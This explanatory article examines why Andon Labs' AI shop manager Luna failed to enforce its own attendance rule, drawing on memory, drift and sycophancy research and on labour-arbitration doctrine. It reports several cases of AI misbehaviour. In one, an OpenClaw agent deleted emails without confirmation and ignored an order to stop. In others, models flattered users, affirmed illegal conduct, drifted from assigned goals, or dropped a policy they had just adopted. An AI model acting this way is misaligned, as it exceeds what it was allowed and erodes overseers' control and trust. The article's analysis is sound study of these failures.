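# When an AI agent fails to apply its own rules consistently over long deployments

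## What happened when an AI shop manager stopped applying its own attendance rule?

An AI agent is a language model that has tools, a goal and permission to take many steps without a person approving each one. Many agents work on a task for minutes or hours, but some now keep the same job for weeks or months (a long deployment). In a few of these jobs, the agent runs a business and manages its staff. It follows its operator's rules and also writes its own, such as rules on opening hours, refunds or what happens when staff are late. Writing a self-imposed rule takes a few minutes, but to apply it the agent has to notice each time its conditions are met, for months.

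Agents sometimes fail at that second part. A lapse is a single occasion when a rule called for action and the agent neither acted nor recorded an exception. Drift is a lasting change in how often or how strictly the agent applies a rule, which no one decided to make. Human managers do both, often enough that employment law and labour arbitration have developed doctrines to deal with the consequences. The most detailed case so far involving an AI manager comes from a small shop in San Francisco. An agent called Luna wrote an attendance rule there in the spring of 2026 and did not apply it to a worker who was late 17 times.

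### How an agent can lose a rule it wrote

A language model produces each output from the text it is given, and the maximum length of that text is called the context window. Software around the model fills the window with the operator's instructions, the latest messages and the result of the last action. A shop generates far more emails, orders and rotas in three months than will fit, so newer text replaces older text.

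The usual remedy is agent memory, which consists of notes and files stored outside the context window. A stored note affects a decision only if the model or the surrounding software retrieves it and puts it back into the window. An agent can therefore have a complete handbook on file and still answer a message about lateness without consulting it.

A human manager who writes a handbook in March will usually remember the gist in July without opening it, because they learned from writing it. A deployed model ordinarily does not learn from its work this way. The technology newsletter Platformer, describing an attempt to build an AI journalist, calls models that improve on the job over time "the white whale of machine learning".

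### Three ideas from employment law

At-will employment is the default in the US, including California. Either side may end the job at any time for any lawful reason, but an employer has less freedom to describe a dismissal as the worker's fault. HCAMag's *Employer fires worker before deadline and loses unemployment misconduct case* describes an employee named Choi who would not sign a handbook because she did not understand its at-will clause. The company gave her a written warning with a deadline of 14 April 2020, fired her on 30 March, and then lost the dispute over whether she had committed misconduct for the purposes of unemployment benefits.

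Just cause, the stricter standard, requires discipline to have a fair reason and follow a fair process. Most union contracts include it, and an employer can also adopt it voluntarily. The model farm handbook in the Agricultural Justice Project's *Simple Disciplinary Process* bars dismissal after probation "without just and sufficient cause", and a worker whose dismissal is found to be unjustified may get the job back with lost earnings. The handbook also sets escalating penalties, with a verbal warning for a minor first violation and a written warning for a second. Luna's attendance rule also used escalating penalties, but with fewer steps.

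Grievance arbitration is a private procedure for settling disputes between a union and an employer under their contract. Canadian Labour Reporter's *Termination Excessive for Alleged Abandonment of Employment* (2011) describes a typical case. A warehouse worker went home ill mid-shift and came back two weeks later with a doctor's note. Company guidelines specified immediate termination for three consecutive days of unauthorised absence, and the company fired her. Her union argued that the employer had no grounds for discipline and that, even if it did, the penalty was too severe. According to the headline, termination was excessive. Arbitrators in such cases read the rule but also ask how the employer has been applying it, so their reasoning suits an AI agent that writes rules and then doesn't apply them.

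### The shop and its handbook

Andon Labs is an AI research startup that puts language models in charge of small real businesses and watches what goes wrong. It worked with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, on Project Vend, in which an agent called Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom, lost money and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Andon Labs later signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood. It gave a Claude-based agent a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to set up a profitable shop there.

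Luna chose the stock (books, candles, prints, games), set the prices and hours, and commissioned a muralist. It also advertised for staff on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone, in some cases offering work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line, while human employees do the physical work. Andon Market opened on 1 April 2026, according to Pirate Wires (2026), which reports that three people were hired before the dismissal. In June, Fortune (2026) had mentioned two, both full-time.

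Luna wrote the handbook six days before the hire, according to TechFeed's Japanese summary of an article from the technology site The Decoder. *A real-life Terminator* (2026), an Inc. report reprinted in The Star, gives the attendance rule: three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness can lead to termination. Luna also acted at least once on what it saw in the shop, updating the handbook after its cameras showed an employee on a smartphone during a slow period, Moneywise reports.

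However clearly the attendance rule is written, a manager can't apply it without a record of every late arrival, a running count over the last 30 days, and a decision each time on whether the worker had an excuse.

### From the first late arrival to the dismissal

One unnamed worker was late to 17 of 23 shifts, once by 68 minutes on a shift worked alone. According to TechFeed, Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and said nothing about the other eleven. The same summary also lists other problems, including personal snacks bought on the company card, ignored instructions and unauthorised absences from the shop floor.

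The worker's lateness passed the threshold for a written warning, unless some of the late arrivals counted as excused. Nobody has published the dates of the shifts, but the shop opened on 1 April and the dismissal came in July, so all 17 late arrivals fell within 122 days at most. If those days are divided into five blocks of no more than 30 days each, at least one block must contain at least four late arrivals.

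The same argument fails for the six late arrivals that Luna recorded, because six can be spread over four months so that no 30-day stretch contains three. A manager who checked the handbook against Luna's log might therefore have concluded, in good faith, that no warning was due. A rule that depends on counting can fail when events go unrecorded, even if the manager looks the rule up.

The word "unexcused" is also hard to apply. Luna at one point told the worker not to worry too much about being late, according to *全球首例AI老板炒员工真相* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (Ifeng). The worker could reasonably think this reassurance excused the lateness. On that reading, the count never reached three, because Luna reset it with each friendly reply.

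People at Andon Labs eventually stepped in. They asked Luna to run "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then, according to The Star, to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit." The first request was a reminder, but the second was closer to a hint that the employee was not a good fit, since managers are seldom asked that about someone everyone wants to keep.

Luna found the handbook but at first proposed no more than a verbal warning, according to TechFeed. Staff replied that the worker had already had several formal talks, which had included a written warning. Luna then reviewed the whole history and recommended dismissal, citing the worker's lateness, breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and general unreliability. It also offered the alternative of a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.

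Humans at the lab reviewed Luna's recommendation and decided to dismiss the employee. Pirate Wires reports that Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, so a person did. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said the company would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical, but did not consider it so because Luna had stated the policy clearly.

How much of this was Luna's decision? Andon Labs announced it as the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee, while describing it in the same post as "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". The second description deserves more weight than the first. Staff chose the moment of the review and its subject, they put the worker's future in question, and they supplied the fact that moved Luna from a warning to a dismissal. Luna contributed the reasoning in between, plus a softer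 option that its reviewers did not take. Petersson's own comparison was with a human manager, who "would have fired this person much earlier". (The company also replayed the situation with other models, to see which of them would have recommended the same.)

### The wider record of Luna and Mona

Andon Labs has a second agent in a similar role, Mona, which runs a café in Stockholm. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays some of Mona's early decisions, such as ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. The baristas displayed the odder purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. Sweden's labour protection authorities also inspected the café, and it passed.

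In the first part of its series on AI bosses, Andon Labs tallied how the two agents, Luna and Mona, had treated their staff. According to TechFeed, they approved all 26 leave requests and responded to 27 unexcused late arrivals without a single formal warning. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* sums up the view of employees and the lab as "kind, but sometimes dumb".

These totals are good evidence that Luna and Mona were lenient, but weaker evidence that they failed to apply a rule, because no known leave policy required them to refuse any of the 26 requests. The run of approvals does indicate that refusals were rare or absent. If either agent had tended to refuse more than about one request in nine, and each request was decided separately, the chance of 26 approvals in a row would have been less than 5 per cent.

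Luna's handbook requires no warning for the first two late arrivals in any 30-day period, and the terms of any lateness rule at Mona's café are unknown. Some of the 27 events were therefore enforcement opportunities, meaning events for which a rule called for action, but others probably were not. Calculating a lapse rate requires the number of opportunities, which Andon Labs' total does not show.

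Still, the two agents, Luna and Mona, worked in different countries with different staff, and both erred in the employee's favour every time. This suggests that the missing document wasn't the only cause, since a human manager who has lost the handbook tends to be erratic, sometimes harsh and sometimes lenient. The employee Pirate Wires interviewed at Andon Market called it "the easiest job I've ever had" and his supervisor "a damn near non-entity".

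Luna was also lenient when it looked for a replacement. It could not reach any of the referees one applicant had listed, but it gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and recommended hiring them. Andon Labs then required one confirmed reference. No referee confirmed, so the applicant was not hired. As with the dismissal, the stricter outcome came only after a human had put a requirement into the conversation, where Luna could not miss it.

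### Where the accounts conflict

Most of the figures above come from Andon Labs, which published a long post on 14 August 2026 and gave interviews. TIME ran an exclusive the same day, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), and Business Insider reported on the company's conversation logs with Luna. Later reports mostly repeat these accounts.

Andon Labs has an interest in the story. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes the shop as having no clear purpose beyond marketing for the startup. But much of what Andon Labs disclosed is unflattering to its product, and the co-worker at the shop confirmed to Pirate Wires that the firing took place and that the dismissed colleague had been unreliable. Several details are in doubt, but the firing itself is not in serious doubt.

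Warnings are the most important of them. The Next Web reports that Luna issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, stopping short only of contractual action. 凤凰网 gives a similar account, and *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) attributes the claim of repeated warnings to Andon Labs.

Other accounts report no warnings. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule*, writes that Luna let the 17 late arrivals pass "without issuing a warning". LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), relaying TIME, says Luna answered "no worries" to all 27 late arrivals. It places all 27 at the San Francisco shop, whereas TechFeed divides them between Luna and Mona. It is also unclear whether the 27 include the dismissed worker's 17.

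The discrepancy is probably due in part to different ideas of what counts as a warning. Luna may well have sent the worker several messages about punctuality that one reporter would call warnings and another would not, because none was the formal written warning the handbook prescribed. But that does not explain the written warning that staff mentioned to Luna during the review. TechFeed's report of that exchange does not make clear who had issued the warning.

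If Luna issued the formal warning, it lost track of its own disciplinary acts as well as its own rule, and its memory was worse than the story of a forgotten handbook suggests. If human staff issued it, the worker had two managers, one of whom did not know what the other had done. The claim that nobody ever warned the worker is the hardest to defend. It could hold only if staff were wrong about their own records, or if the formal warning came after Andon Labs had compiled its total of 27.

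A written warning lets a worker know that they may be fired the next time they are late, which they wouldn't learn from seventeen cheerful replies.

The reports also differ on Luna's first proposal. TechFeed says it was a verbal warning, 凤凰网 says a written one, and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* says a formal one, which fits "written" better. The handbook prescribed a written warning for three late arrivals in 30 days. If Luna proposed that, it applied its rule correctly as soon as it had the text, and its only problem was retrieving the rule. If it proposed a verbal warning, it was more lenient than the rule required even with the text available. TechFeed's account is the most detailed, but it also puts the shop's opening in 2025, a year too early, so its detail doesn't settle which version is right.

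News outlets disagree about which model Luna runs on. The Next Web says Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star and TechFeed say Claude Opus 4.8. AI News Digest's *Anthropic Shipped Opus 4.8, but Its Heaviest Users Were Writing Config Files* (2026) dates the release of Opus 4.8 to the end of May. The shop had been open for two months by then, so Luna cannot have started on that model. Andon Labs most likely began with Sonnet 4.6 and switched during the deployment, though none of the three outlets reports a switch.

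If that is right, one model wrote the handbook and another recommended a dismissal under it, with only the files in agent memory connecting the two. The change of model could also have affected how strict the manager was. *Claude Opus 4.8 advertises its uncertainty* describes Opus 4.8 as about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in code pass without comment. This comparison involves code rather than staff, and Opus 4.7 rather than Sonnet 4.6, so it is only a reason for caution. Some of the apparent change of mind may have come from the switch between models.

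Accounts differ on the less important question of how long the lateness went on. The Star says Luna took "weeks" to act, while The Next Web says months. There were 23 shifts between the April opening and the July dismissal, so either could be true of a part-time worker. The accounts agree much more closely on Andon Labs' explanation for the delay, which is that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's working memory. *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), a note from the human-resources consultancy Employment Practices Solutions, repeats that phrase from TIME.

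### Who the employer is

Andon Labs, not Luna, is the legal employer of everyone at the shop, and the staff have guaranteed pay and ordinary employment protections. At the launch, the company said that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", adding "For now", according to Fortune. This arrangement protects the staff and puts the legal risk on Andon Labs. Luna once approved a seven-day week of shifts that may have breached California labour law, and the company would bear any liability for that. In law, the handbook Luna wrote also counts as the company's, as does Luna's failure to act on the eleven late arrivals.

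No known account of the shop mentions a union. Without a union contract, there is normally no grievance procedure or arbitrator, and California's at-will default applied unless Andon Labs had promised its staff something better. Under that default, the company could have dismissed this worker after the first late arrival, after the seventeenth, or for another lawful reason, and the neglected rule would not by itself have made the dismissal unlawful. The arbitration doctrines do not bind Andon Market, but they are a useful comparison because arbitrators have spent decades deciding how far a written rule can still be enforced after the manager in charge of it has stopped applying it. That question seldom arises under at-will law.

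## Why do AI agents stop applying rules they wrote themselves?

Andon Labs attributes the failure to the handbook disappearing from Luna's memory. According to TechFeed, the company considers this typical of current agents, which follow direct instructions well but are poor at retaining knowledge over long periods and at acting unprompted. Those are two different faults, and several others could have produced the same record of 17 late arrivals. The cause matters because different faults need different fixes. Better search might help an agent that never sees its rule, but one that finds the rule and then waives it would need something else, such as a stricter model.

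### When the rule drops out of the text

When an agent's context window fills up, the software can cut the oldest messages, or it can have the model summarize the conversation and then delete the original, which developers call compaction. The summary keeps whatever looked useful when the model wrote it. If everyone arrived on time that day, a rule about the third late arrival in 30 days doesn't look useful, and the model may shrink it to something like "staff handbook completed".

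A well-known example involves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, posted screenshots on X of an exchange with her agent. She had told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she confirmed. The agent did this for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the volume of text triggered compaction. The agent then began deleting messages without asking. It continued after she told it to stop from her phone, so she had to run to her computer to halt it. Yue concluded that compaction had removed her instruction. Her explanation fits the timing, but it rests on a single run on a private machine.

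Yue, not the agent, had set that rule. It was a prohibition, so losing it led to deletions, which she noticed within minutes. Luna's attendance rule required action, so when it was lost, nothing happened, which is much harder to notice from outside.

If compaction caused the lapse at Andon Market, Luna should have applied the rule up to some date and then stopped abruptly. Accounts of its warnings conflict, so it is unclear whether this happened. Ynetnews reports that Luna documented the lateness and gave escalating warnings under its own policy, which would mean that it had the rule, or at least the gist of it, for a time. Other accounts say Luna gave no warnings, in which case it would have had to lose the rule very early. That is possible, since The Next Web reports that Luna lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in.

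A full context window doesn't explain every failure in a long run, though. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending-machine business, with more than 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per run. Every model had runs that derailed, some because the model forgot orders or misread delivery schedules. The failures didn't clearly correlate with when the context window filled up.

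A rule can also lose influence while it is still in the context window. Li, Liu, Bashkansky and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave two chatbots different system prompts (standing instructions at the start of the text), let them talk to each other, and tested whether they kept following those instructions. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 both drifted significantly within eight rounds. Li and colleagues traced the drift to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text when it produces the next word. The system prompt received less attention as the conversation grew. Both models are now several generations old and the eight-round figure is out of date, but the same mechanism could still operate over much longer runs.

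A simple way to tell a missing rule from a faded one is to ask the agent to state the rule with its search tools switched off. The agent will fail or make something up if the text is gone, but if the rule has only faded, it will quote the rule correctly and still not apply it.

### A handbook that stays in the drawer

Luna found the handbook when staff told it to search, so the file still existed. But the copy in Luna's context window was gone, and apparently nothing had led Luna to fetch another.

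Whether an agent fetches a stored note depends on how its developers built the memory. Some systems load certain files into every context window, some automatically search for notes that resemble the incoming message, and some let the model decide when to search. A model that decides for itself has little reason to suspect that a relevant rule exists once no trace of the rule is left in the window. Luna's search history would help show where the failure occurred. If Luna ran no search when a worker reported being late, nothing prompted it to look. If a search returned the wrong notes, the search tool is the likely cause. If the search returned the handbook and Luna still sent a friendly reply, memory was not the problem.

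Luna updated the handbook after seeing an employee on a smartphone, so it could access the handbook at least some of the time. If it made that update after the lateness began, it knew about the handbook, and perhaps had it open, while it was failing to apply the attendance rule.

Memory failures can also hurt the worker. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista in Stockholm, told AFP that Mona "does not remember his holiday requests". Whether forgetting hurts or helps the worker depends on what the agent forgets. Forgetting a disciplinary rule helps the worker, so forgetfulness alone could explain some of the leniency in the two agents' record.

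However, forgetfulness doesn't explain why Luna and Mona approved some leave requests. According to LobsterBlog, seven of the requests they approved came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the store closed. Even an agent that had forgotten the handbook could see that a store can't open without staff.

### Waiting for a prompt

A language model does nothing between calls. The software runs it when a message arrives, a timer goes off or a tool returns a result, and the model then responds to that event. A late arrival may produce such an event, for example an apologetic text or a camera image, but no additional event occurs when it is the third late arrival in 30 days. The agent learns that only by counting the late arrivals in the log.

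Reports seem to conflict on how much Luna does unprompted. *On Running a Real Business*, a first-person post in Luna's name, describes dozens of decisions a day on suppliers, prices, stock and staff schedules, most of them made without human input. In one week, Luna approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art consignment deals and changes to employee schedules. When a checkout tool broke, it immediately told "the Board", its human overseers. But The Next Web writes that every important decision so far has followed a human prompt.

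Both can be true, although the post deserves less weight because it is the shop's account of itself. Most routine business decisions have a trigger, such as a supplier's email or a checkout that won't work, but nothing similar prompts a review of a worker's record. Nobody writes in to request one, the worker is especially unlikely to, and no tool breaks if it doesn't happen.

Luna could say no to this worker in the moment. Barmann, drawing on Andon Labs' post, describes the worker asking to go on a snack run with the company card. Luna approved, then changed its mind, but the worker bought the snacks anyway. Another time, the worker announced a trip to a shop while nobody else was minding the store, and Luna replied "STOP". Luna had more trouble going back later to consider what several such incidents meant together.

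A tester could check whether Luna needs only a reason to start by adding a weekly task that reads only "review attendance" and doesn't mention the handbook or any particular worker. If Luna then counted the late arrivals, looked up the rule and issued a warning, a reason to start was what it had been missing. In July, Andon Labs' staff gave Luna a reason to start and told it to search its memory at the same time, so the incident can't show which of the two made the difference.

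### Pleasing whoever is talking

Language models tend to agree with the people they talk to. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, quoting another source, defines as a model's tendency to "single-mindedly pursue human approval". *Sycophancy Is a Safety Issue, Not a Feature* (Bob, 2026) summarises a Stanford experiment, published in *Science*, that tested 11 models on interpersonal advice. The models endorsed the user's position 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. They affirmed deceptive, illegal or socially irresponsible behaviour 47 per cent of the time.

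A manager with this tendency will find lateness hard to punish, because the employee who apologises is in the conversation and the customer who found the door locked usually isn't. LobsterBlog quotes Luna giving a similar account of itself after it let an employee work every day in May to save for a car: "I was optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one." A model's explanation of its own past behaviour is weak evidence, though, because the model has only the text to go on, like any other reader.

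Comparing models gives better evidence. LobsterBlog reports that in Andon Labs' tests of conflicts between staff and business interests, GLM 5.2 sided with employees 63 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74 per cent of the time. Agents therefore differ a good deal in how they treat staff even before they have forgotten anything. The leniency isn't limited to Anthropic's models either, since Mona was running on Google's Gemini when AFP visited the café.

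A sycophantic agent would judge the same facts leniently when talking to the worker and strictly when talking to the boss. Luna's behaviour fits this pattern. It was lenient during months of talking to the worker, then recommended dismissal after talking to Andon Labs' staff, who had asked whether this person was the right fit. Accounts differ on how hard the staff pushed. Ynetnews writes that a manager told Luna the policy existed and had to be enforced. In LobsterBlog's retelling of the TIME report, Luna gave way only after the manager made clear that termination was the desired outcome. Barmann thought the humans seemed to have led Luna to its decision.

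If those descriptions are right, the same willingness to go along with people could have produced both the "no worries" and the recommendation to dismiss, so the dismissal doesn't show that Luna had stopped being lenient.

### Continuing its own pattern

Models pick up patterns from the text in their context window and continue them. Developers rely on this when they put a few worked examples into a prompt instead of explaining a task. An agent's own earlier replies can also serve as examples. After several cheerful answers to late arrivals, the most natural continuation is another cheerful answer, even if the handbook requires something else.

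Arike, Donoway, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) measured how far agents drift from an assigned goal in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They gave agents a goal in the system prompt, had them run simulated stock trading, and then pressured them towards a competing objective. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some degree. The drift correlated with a growing tendency to match patterns in the text as the context got longer, which suggests that drift depends on the content of the context as well as its length.

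*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the trading test on newer models, which mostly kept to their goals even under adversarial pressure. But when the researchers started the same models partway through a run, with a history produced by a weaker agent as it drifted from its goal, many of them continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted.

Models also struggle to recover from a bad start in ordinary conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi, Zhou and colleagues split complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces and revealed them over several turns. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39 per cent lower than when the models got the whole instruction at once. The models lost little of their underlying ability but became much less reliable, largely because they guessed at an answer early and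 kept relying on it after better information arrived. None of these tasks involved managing staff, but what happened with Luna is fairly similar. Its first reply to a late worker amounted to a guess that lateness wasn't serious, and the evidence against that guess arrived one shift at a time.

If this explanation is right, deleting Luna's old replies while keeping the attendance log should make it stricter. Enforcement should also become less likely after each friendly reply. Luna formally recorded six of the 17 late arrivals. If those six fell mostly at the beginning, Luna drifted from a stricter practice, but if they were scattered throughout, it was careless from the start.

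### A new model with old files

Operators of long deployments replace the underlying model when a better one comes out. Luna's model has probably been replaced at least twice. The reports from August suggest it changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 before the dismissal. A photograph published on 2 December with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows a screen in the shop that gives Luna's origin as "Claude Fable 5.2".

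A new model can read the old files, but it may not interpret them as its predecessor did. Suppose the predecessor meant "unexcused" strictly when it wrote the handbook but didn't record that. The new model then has only the word itself and months of correspondence in which nobody seems to have taken it seriously. *Inherited Goal Drift* suggests that even a stronger model may adopt the habits it finds in the record.

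A model switch should be the easiest cause to identify, because the operator knows when it happened. If the agent's strictness changes at the same time, while the files and the staff stay the same, the model is probably a cause. If the lapses at Andon Market began in April, a switch to Opus 4.8 can't explain why they began, because that model did not come out until the end of May. The switch could have contributed to how they ended.

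### What counts as "unexcused"?

The discussion so far has assumed that Luna's rule clearly called for a warning. When a rule is vague, an agent can seem to neglect it while applying it leniently. Luna recorded six of the late arrivals, and it may have read the handbook leniently, treating those six as unexcused and the other eleven as excused.

This explanation is less plausible than the others. An agent that sorts excuses would normally note why it had accepted them, and TechFeed describes Luna as saying nothing about the eleven. Luna also didn't defend its earlier tolerance when staff challenged it, and it listed the lateness as a ground for dismissal. This second point is weak evidence, though, because sycophancy would also make an agent abandon a defensible reading as soon as its employer seemed unhappy.

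A rule's vagueness is easy to measure separately from the agent. Several people, or several models, can each read the handbook and the 17 sets of messages and mark every late arrival as excused or unexcused. If they mostly agree and Luna's record differs, the fault lies with Luna. If they disagree, the wording is at least part of the cause, and no improvement to memory would have made enforcement consistent.

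### What the replays found

In one experiment on the dismissal itself, Andon Labs replayed the situation three times with each of seven models to see whether they would recommend dismissal. Four models did so every time. GPT-5.6 Terra never did, and Andon Labs offered no explanation, TechFeed reports. The other two models recommended dismissal at most twice each, so the total was between 12 and 16 recommendations out of 21.

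More capable models chose dismissal more consistently. The Star likewise reports Andon Labs' view that the most advanced models would have reached Luna's verdict while weaker ones would have hesitated. Andon Labs also tested GPT-4o after a user on X predicted that it would not fire anyone, and it chose dismissal in 20 per cent of runs. GPT-4o has a reputation for flattery. Georgetown Law recounts that an update OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 made it so agreeable that it endorsed harmful ideas. Sycophancy may explain the low figure, but GPT-4o is also much older and weaker than the other models.

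The replays suggest that retrieval and initiative failed at Andon Market more than judgement did. When given the worker's history and asked to assess it, most of the models readily concluded that the worker should be dismissed, and Luna could do the same in July. If Luna could weigh the evidence all along, it lacked an occasion to do so between April and July, because nobody had put the rule and the record together and asked about them. This is the simplest explanation of the incident and is probably right, though it may be incomplete.

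Three runs per model are too few to support much more. A model that recommends dismissal 37 per cent of the time has about a one in twenty chance of recommending it in all three runs, and a model that recommends it 63 per cent of the time has the same chance of never recommending it. GPT-5.6 Terra's zero is therefore weak evidence of a principled objection to firing people. If its true rate were 20 per cent, the same as GPT-4o's, it would recommend no dismissals in three runs slightly more than half the time.

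More runs would fix that problem but not the next one, which is that every run used the same scenario. There was one worker with an unusually bad record, and one employer that had already shown what it was thinking. If the replays kept the staff's question about whether the employee was the right fit, they measured how models respond to a broad hint as well as how they judge lateness. A sycophantic model and a fair-minded one might both recommend dismissal, for different reasons. (GPT-4o's result is a little awkward for this objection, because a model known for flattery ought to have taken the hint. Perhaps it was more anxious to please the absent worker, or just less capable of putting the case together.)

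Choosing dismissal is also a questionable measure of good judgement. Luna's handbook put a written warning before any termination, and Luna had offered a final warning as an alternative. A model that preferred the warning may have followed the handbook more closely than the four that always chose dismissal.

Most importantly, the replays began too late to test the main claim. By the time staff asked for a review, the failures of retrieval and initiative had already happened. To compare them with failures of judgement, Andon Labs would need to restart the run just after the third late arrival and separately vary whether the handbook is in the context window and whether anyone asks for a review. If adding the handbook is enough to produce a warning, the problem was retrieval. If the model issues a warning only when someone asks for a review, the problem was initiative. If it has the handbook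 and is asked for a review but still replies "no worries", the problem is judgement or a tendency to please people. Running each version with both a clean history and Luna's own friendly replies would show how much those earlier replies matter. Four versions with two histories each, at 20 runs apiece, would take 160 runs per model.

### Whose rules did the experiments test?

The controlled experiments on drift all used rules or goals that came from someone other than the agent. Li and colleagues wrote the system prompts, and Arike and colleagues chose the trading goals, which *Inherited Goal Drift* then reused. Laban and colleagues had a simulated user give the instructions. None of these experiments had an agent write a policy and then checked, weeks later, whether the agent still followed it.

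Authorship might matter because it affects where a rule is stored and how much priority the model gives it. An operator's instructions usually sit in the system prompt, which the software supplies at every step, while an agent's own rules usually end up in a file. Developers also train models to give some kinds of text priority over others. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) ranked system messages highest, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, and tool results lowest. Under that ranking, a handbook that an agent wrote itself and retrieved with a search tool would be near the bottom, below a worker's plea that arrived as a user message. This remains a hypothesis about Luna, because Claude models may not follow the same order and *Inherited Goal Drift* found that how well a model followed such a hierarchy was a poor predictor of how well it resisted drift.

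Andon Labs' replays of the hiring that followed the dismissal are the closest thing to a test of a self-imposed rule. The applicant had missed the first scheduled interview, according to Barmann, and had changed jobs often, which the models took as a sign of broad experience. They recommended hiring in all 21 replays. Andon Labs then reminded them of what had gone wrong with the dismissed worker, and in 18 of the 21 they changed their position and said that someone should check references before any hire. The models adopted this policy themselves, though only after a strong nudge. After the trial shift, with no referee yet contacted, they still recommended hiring in 17 of the 21 replays, TechFeed reports.

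If these were the same 21 runs throughout, at least 14 of them first called for references and later recommended hiring without one. That may have been reasonable, since trying to reach a referee is a kind of check and a trial shift gives an employer new information about an applicant. But the reversal happened within a single hiring decision rather than over four months, and the models had stated the policy only a few steps earlier, so forgetting is a poor explanation. It seems more likely that the models dropped the rule because it would have kept a likeable applicant from getting the job, which an agent with a perfect memory could also do.

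## When does a rule that has gone unenforced stop justifying discipline?

The worker at Andon Market saw only Luna's friendly replies and could not tell whether Luna had lost its handbook, was interpreting it leniently or was just being agreeable. Labour arbitrators usually care less about why a manager did not enforce a rule than about what a reasonable worker would have concluded from the lack of enforcement.

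*Past Practice and the Administration of Collective Bargaining Agreements*, a 1961 paper by the arbitrator Richard Mittenthal, describes an imaginary plant where managers had always overlooked lateness of less than five minutes. This lateness became extremely common. Management then disciplined a few employees for it without telling anyone that its policy had changed. Mittenthal doubted that the company had just cause.

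Contracts seldom define just cause, because nobody could list in advance everything that might justify discipline. Mittenthal argued that the daily handling of cases gradually defines it, so employees learn what their plant accepts. The workers in his example came in late, as everyone did, in full view of their supervisors. Once management tells the staff that it will no longer ignore lateness, it can take reasonable disciplinary action. The notice applies only to later shifts, because employees had no warning before it.

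The example also applies narrowly. Mittenthal wrote elsewhere in the same paper that a practice extends no further than the circumstances that produced it, so managers at a plant who tolerate four minutes have not agreed to tolerate forty.

### Lax enforcement, waiver and condonation

Mittenthal's plant is a case of lax enforcement, meaning an employer's known failure to apply a rule. Lax enforcement affects everyone the rule covers, and a clear notice ends it. Condonation concerns a particular incident. An employer that knowingly overlooks misconduct can't fairly use it later as grounds for punishment. Waiver means giving up a right, here the right to punish a breach, by words or conduct. Lawyers usually define it as the intentional surrender of a known right.

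The differences show up once the employer posts its notice. Suppose Mittenthal's managers announce on a Monday that they will start punishing lateness. A worker who is late on Tuesday can't rely on the old tolerance. A worker who was late the previous Friday, and whose supervisor excused it, can still argue condonation despite Monday's notice.

In *McIntyre v. Hockin* (1889), an Ontario court treated an employer's forgiveness of misconduct as conditional on good behaviour afterwards. If the employee offends again, the employer may weigh the condoned offences together with the new one.

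These doctrines share a concern with notice. St. Antoine (2005), in *The Common Law of the Workplace*, a handbook by members of the US National Academy of Arbitrators, explains that it is unfair to punish people for conduct they had no reason to think unacceptable. An employer must therefore normally announce its rules and give some idea of the penalties. Failing to enforce a rule can undo that notice. Most workers who have read that lateness leads to a warning, but have been late several times without getting one, would trust their own experience over the written rule.

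Consistent enforcement can make even a harsh penalty defensible. In one case that St. Antoine collects, a coffee shop fired a worker for stealing a 58-cent can of orange juice. The arbitrator upheld the dismissal because the shop had a firm, well-publicised policy against any theft and had always enforced it.

### Daugherty's seven tests

The most famous attempt to turn just cause into a checklist comes from an attendance case. Daugherty (1966), in *Enterprise Wire Co*, had to decide whether a wire manufacturer could dismiss a worker it had hired less than six months earlier. The contract required "proper cause" but didn't define it, so he supplied his own criteria. In shortened form, they are:

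1. Did the employer warn the employee of the likely consequences of the conduct?
2. Does the rule have a reasonable connection to the orderly, efficient and safe running of the business, and to the performance the employer can properly expect?
3. Did the employer try to find out, before it imposed discipline, whether the employee had broken the rule?
4. Did it investigate fairly and objectively?
5. Did the investigation produce substantial evidence of guilt?
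6. Has the employer applied its rules and penalties to all employees even-handedly?
7. Does the penalty fit the seriousness of the offence and the employee's record?

A single "no" normally means that the employer lacked just cause. When the "no" is weak and the other answers are strong, Daugherty allowed the arbitrator to reduce the penalty instead of cancelling it, for example by reinstating the worker without back pay.

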